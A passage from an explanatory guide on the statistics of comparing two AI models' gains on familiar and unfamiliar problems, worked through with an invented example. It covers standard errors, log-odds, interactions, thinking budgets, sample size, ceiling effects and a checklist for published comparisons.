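
| Decision | Choice |
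|---|---|
| Claim | The newer model is better at unfamiliar problems, and its gain is not concentrated in familiar ones |
| Score | Share of final answers exactly right, with answers of one to three digits in both sets |
| Models | One fixed version of each, without tools or web access |
| Thinking budget | 4,000 tokens per problem for both models, then 32,000 for the newer one |
| Scale | Percentage points, with log-odds as a check |
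| Results that would count against the claim | A gain of less than 10 points on unfamiliar problems, or a gain more than 5 points larger on familiar problems than on unfamiliar ones |

The evaluator tries out prompts on a separate set of problems that don't count toward the final score. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, adjusting prompts on the scored problems is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The plan can't rule out that the newer model was trained more on word problems in general. Fine-tuning both models on the same practice set would help with that, if the company allowed it.

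### The gains in percentage points

With 4,000 tokens per problem, the models score as follows:

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 62% (310 of 500) | 35% (175 of 500) |
| Newer model | 88% (440 of 500) | 58% (290 of 500) |
| Gain in points | 26 | 23 |

The gain is 3 points larger on familiar problems. To see whether chance could explain this, the evaluator needs the standard error, which measures how much a result would typically vary with a different sample of problems. For a share p of n problems, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, describe how to compare two estimates that each have a standard error. The method is to square the standard errors, add them and take the square root. The difference between two gains depends on four scores, so the sum has four terms:

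√(0.62 × 0.38/500 + 0.88 × 0.12/500 + 0.35 × 0.65/500 + 0.58 × 0.42/500) ≈ 0.0403

That is about 4.03 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 7.9 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a gain that is 4.9 points larger on unfamiliar problems to a gain that is 10.9 points larger on familiar ones.

The same method gives a margin of 6.0 points for the 23-point gain on unfamiliar problems. Even the low end of that range, 17 points, is well above the plan's 10 points, so the data support the first half of the claim. The second half remains undecided because the range for the difference between the two gains includes both zero and values well above 5. Reporting only "no significant difference" would suggest that the two gains are more alike than the data can show.

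These calculations treat the answers as independent, although both models answered the same problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting the two models' scores on each problem and calculating the standard error of those differences. This makes the margin smaller if the models tend to miss the same problems. Suppose only the older model was right on 20 of the familiar problems and 35 of the unfamiliar ones. The margin then falls from 7.9 points to 6.7.

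Related problems, such as GSM-Symbolic's 50 versions of each template, have the opposite effect. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the usual one. A mixed model like the one used to recheck GSM-Symbolic can account for both kinds of dependence.

### The same results in log-odds

The odds of a right answer are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

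log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, higher scores are positive, and lower scores are negative. These are the same results on the new scale:

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | ln(310/190) = 0.49 | ln(175/325) = −0.62 |
| Newer model | ln(440/60) = 1.99 | ln(290/210) = 0.32 |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.50 | 0.94 |

The gain on familiar problems is now larger by 0.56. CBU statistics Wiki's *Testing an odds ratio* gives the variance of one such gain as the sum of 1 divided by each of its four counts. Two gains have eight counts, so the standard error of their difference is

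√(1/310 + 1/190 + 1/440 + 1/60 + 1/175 + 1/325 + 1/290 + 1/210) ≈ 0.21

The 95% range is about 0.15 to 0.97. If the gains were really equal in log-odds, a difference this large would appear less than 1% of the time. This calculation also treats the answers as independent.

A logistic regression does the whole analysis at once:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × new + β₂ × familiar + β₃ × new × familiar

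P is the probability of a right answer. "New" is 1 for the newer model and 0 for the older one, and "familiar" is 1 for a familiar problem and 0 for an unfamiliar one. The invented data give β₀ = −0.62, β₁ = 0.94, β₂ = 1.11 and β₃ = 0.56. β₃, called an interaction, is the extra gain on familiar problems. With this coding, β₁ is the gain on unfamiliar problems only, though readers often mistake it for the average gain, which is 1.22.

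### Why the two analyses disagree

To see the disagreement, we can calculate what the newer model would have scored on unfamiliar problems if its two gains had been equal. *The Problem with Interactions* (Grossmann, 2025) does this for an imaginary experiment and gets a different answer on every scale. In the invented study, an equal gain in percentage points would have raised the score from 35% to 61%, and an equal gain in log-odds would have raised it to 71%. The actual score of 58% is close to 61% and far below 71%.

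The log-odds scale gives more weight to improvements near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while going from 88% to 89% adds 0.10. The newer model's gain on familiar problems brought its score close to 100%, so that gain counts for more in log-odds. Ratios give a third result, as they did in the chess study. The number of right answers rose by 42% on familiar problems and by 66% on unfamiliar ones, so by this measure the newer model improved more on unfamiliar problems.

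In psychology, Geoffrey Loftus showed in 1978 that a change of scale can remove some interactions. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, warn against drawing conclusions about mental processes from such interactions. The exception is a crossover interaction. If the older model had been better on one kind of problem and the newer model on the other, the two gains would differ on any scale that keeps higher scores above lower ones.

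The result is also the same on every scale if the older model scores the same on both kinds of problem. The evaluator could add harder familiar problems until the older model scored about 35% on the familiar set too. If the newer model then scored higher on the familiar set than on the other set, it would have gained more on the familiar set on any scale. But the familiar problems would then be harder for people, so this works best as a second analysis alongside the original.

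### Choosing a scale for a reason

Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, show how the choice of scale affects decisions. In their simulated company, a mentoring programme cuts the share of remote staff who quit from 4.5% to 1.1%, and the share of on-site staff from 46.0% to 32.1%. The programme works better for remote staff in log-odds but much better for on-site staff in percentage points, so a company that wants to keep as many people as possible this year should mentor on-site staff first. Rohrer and Arslan recommend reporting the results on every scale one could justify.

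Percentage points are the natural choice for someone who will use the newer model on a fixed mix of problems, because they count the extra problems solved. Separating recall from reasoning requires some idea of how familiarity raises a score. A simple one is the formula for leaked questions, score = s + c × (1 − s), where s is the share of problems that a model solves without help from familiarity, and c is the share of the rest that it solves because of familiarity.

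The unfamiliar scores give s directly, as 35% for the older model and 58% for the newer one. The familiar scores then give c:

- Older model: 0.35 + c × 0.65 = 0.62, so c is 42%.
- Newer model: 0.58 + c × 0.42 = 0.88, so c is 71%.

On this account, the newer model improved in both ways. If c had stayed at 42%, the model would have scored about 75% on familiar problems instead of 88%. This is probably the most useful reading of the invented data, but it depends on the strong assumption that both sets would be equally hard for the models if neither were familiar. The volunteers' results support that assumption only indirectly.

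### Adding time to think

In a third run, the newer model may use 32,000 tokens per problem. It scores 95% on familiar problems and 84% on unfamiliar ones. The evaluator can divide the total gain by going from the older model to the newer one at the same budget, and then raising the budget:

| Gain in points | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model, same budget | 26 | 23 |
| Longer thinking by the newer model | 7 | 26 |
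| Total | 33 | 49 |

Changing the model accounted for about four fifths of the total gain on familiar problems, but slightly more than half of the gain on unfamiliar problems came from the extra time. If the company had published only the 49-point gain, readers could easily have credited all of it to a better model.

This division depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the evaluator also gives the older model 32,000 tokens and it scores 66% and 40%. For unfamiliar problems, raising the token limit first adds only 5 points, and changing the model afterwards adds 44. A fairer description is that the extra tokens alone add 5 points, the newer model alone adds 23, and the remaining 21 appear only when the newer model has the extra tokens. Those 21 points are evidence that the newer model makes better use of extra tokens. Without the fourth run, the evaluator would have attributed those points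 to the extra tokens alone.

### How many problems the study needs

The plan treated a difference of more than 5 points between the gains as important. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models, and a version for the difference between two gains is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [sum of p(1 − p) for the four scores] / δ²

The value 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference, and δ is the size of that difference. With the invented scores, the sum is 0.812. For a difference of 5 points, n is about 7.85 × 0.812/0.0025, or 2,550 problems of each kind. Comparing the models problem by problem, as in the earlier example, would reduce n to about 1,850.

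With only 500 of each kind, the study had about a 24% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference. The true difference would have to be about 11 points for that chance to reach 80%.

A difference between gains usually needs more data than the gains themselves, because it tends to be smaller and has a wider margin. The average of the two gains is 24.5 points, with a margin of 4.0, half the margin on their difference. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, is about an interaction half as large as the main effect. Its standard error is twice as large, so the ratio of the effect to its standard error is a quarter of the main effect's, and matching that ratio takes 4², or 16, times as much data. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. If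 it did detect the interaction, the estimate would be more than three times too large on average, because only an overestimate could pass the test. Larger differences need less data. If a model gained 40 points on one kind of problem and none on the other, the difference would be twice the average gain and no harder to detect.

Published comparisons often have far fewer problems in the later group, which is the one that matters. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), a test of data-science programming, has 904 tasks from before June 2024 and 96 from later. GPT-5.4 passed 67.6% of the earlier tasks and 60.4% of the later ones. The margin of error on that 7-point drop is about plus or minus 10 points, almost entirely because there were so few later tasks. *DSEffi-Bench* rightly treats the comparison as a check for leaked answers, not as proof that the models had none.

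When new problems are expensive, asking each one several times makes smaller gains detectable. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, collecting ten answers to each instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5. More than ten answers help little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from which questions are in the test. Repeated runs also show how much of a gap is noise. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

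### Floors and ceilings

A test can't show much improvement if a model starts near 0% or 100%. A gain of 1.5 in log-odds takes a model from 50% to 82%, but only from 3% to 12% or from 95% to 99%, which many people would see as much smaller improvements.

In the third run of the invented study, longer thinking added 7 points on familiar problems and 26 on unfamiliar ones. The 19-point difference is far larger than its margin of 6.4, but the model already scored 88% on familiar problems, so it could not have gained more than 12 points there. In log-odds, the gains are 0.95 and 1.34, and their difference of 0.38 has a standard error of 0.29, so it could easily be chance. The model clearly solved more unfamiliar problems with the extra time. It is uncertain whether extra time generally helps more with unfamiliar problems than with familiar ones, because the familiar set had so few unsolved problems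 left.

Using log-odds doesn't fix a test that is too easy. At 95%, the newer model got 25 familiar problems wrong. If the answer key was wrong on 10 of those, correcting it would raise the model's score to 97% and its log-odds from 2.94 to 3.48. This change is about as large as the 0.56 that made the earlier result significant. When a score is near the top of the scale, someone should read every wrong answer before interpreting it.

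Guessing also creates a floor, so on a four-option test a rise from 26% to 30% may be a model's first real progress. The simplest solution to both problems is to try the test on a few models beforehand and choose questions on which the older and newer models will both probably score between about 20% and 80%.

### What different patterns suggest

An evaluator rarely gets a result that fits only one explanation. This table lists the explanation that each pattern supports most, along with the main alternative to check:

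| Pattern | Best-supported explanation | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain on old public questions, little on new ones of the same kind and difficulty | The newer model saw the old questions or close copies | The new questions are too hard or too easy to show a gain |
| Gain on new familiar problems, none on unfamiliar ones | Practice with that kind of problem | The unfamiliar problems are too hard for both models |
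| Similar gains on both kinds at equal budgets | Better reasoning | Better reading of instructions or answer formats |
| Gain on both kinds, but larger on familiar problems on every reasonable scale | Better reasoning and more help from familiarity | The two kinds differ in difficulty for models |
| Gain only when the newer model has more time | Longer thinking | The newer model uses time better, which the older model's score at the same budget would show |
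| Gain in one answer format only | Practice with the format | Errors in extracting answers from the other format |
| Clear lead with one attempt, almost none with a hundred | Greater reliability on problems that both can solve | Lucky guesses over many attempts |

Some real studies have found similar patterns. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested models on prediction markets, where people bet on events. For events before their training cutoffs, four Claude models did at least as well on heavily traded markets as on lightly traded ones. For events after the cutoffs, they did worse on the heavily traded ones. The paper's explanation is that the models remembered prominent events. The reversal might also have occurred because prominent events became harder to predict, but a small Qwen model showed no reversal. This only modestly supports the memory explanation, because the Qwen model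 forecast worse than a simple base rate.

*AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a test of generating research ideas, found that newer models scored higher although they could hardly recite any of the papers behind the questions. Among 21 models, those that could reproduce more of a paper scored slightly lower. That correlation is weak evidence by itself because there was so little recall to compare. The near absence of recall is better evidence that memorized papers didn't produce the gain, but training on research writing could still have done so.

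### A checklist for published comparisons

- What exactly is the claim, and did the evaluators choose the score and the scale before seeing the results? A claim about reasoning needs more than a higher total.
- Does the score require a whole answer to be right? If so, the familiar and unfamiliar answers should be about equally long.
- Which versions of the models took part? Two versions from the same generation can differ more than two generations do.
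- When did the questions and their answers become public, compared with each model's cutoff? Questions from between the two cutoffs favour the newer model.
- Did both models have the same thinking budget, number of attempts, tools and harness? The best comparisons also report how many tokens each model used and test more than one budget.
- Could the newer model have had more practice with this kind of test? Unfamiliar problems, several answer formats or equal fine-tuning can help to find out.
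- Who decided which problems were unfamiliar, and how do the evaluators know that these weren't simply harder?
- How many problems are in the smallest group? A test with 1,000 questions may have only 96 in the group that matters.
- Is there a margin of error on the difference between the gains? Data Colada, a blog about research methods, warns against concluding that two effects differ because only one of them is significant. Gains of 10 and 5 points, each with a margin of 6, differ by 5 points with a margin of about 8.5.
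- Does the conclusion survive a change from percentage points to log-odds? If it doesn't, the evaluators should explain why their scale suits the question.
- Are any scores near 0%, near 100% or near the level of guessing? A small gain there may say more about the test than about the model.
- Do the evaluators publish every run, including failures, and each model's answer to each question? With those, a reader can redo the calculations.
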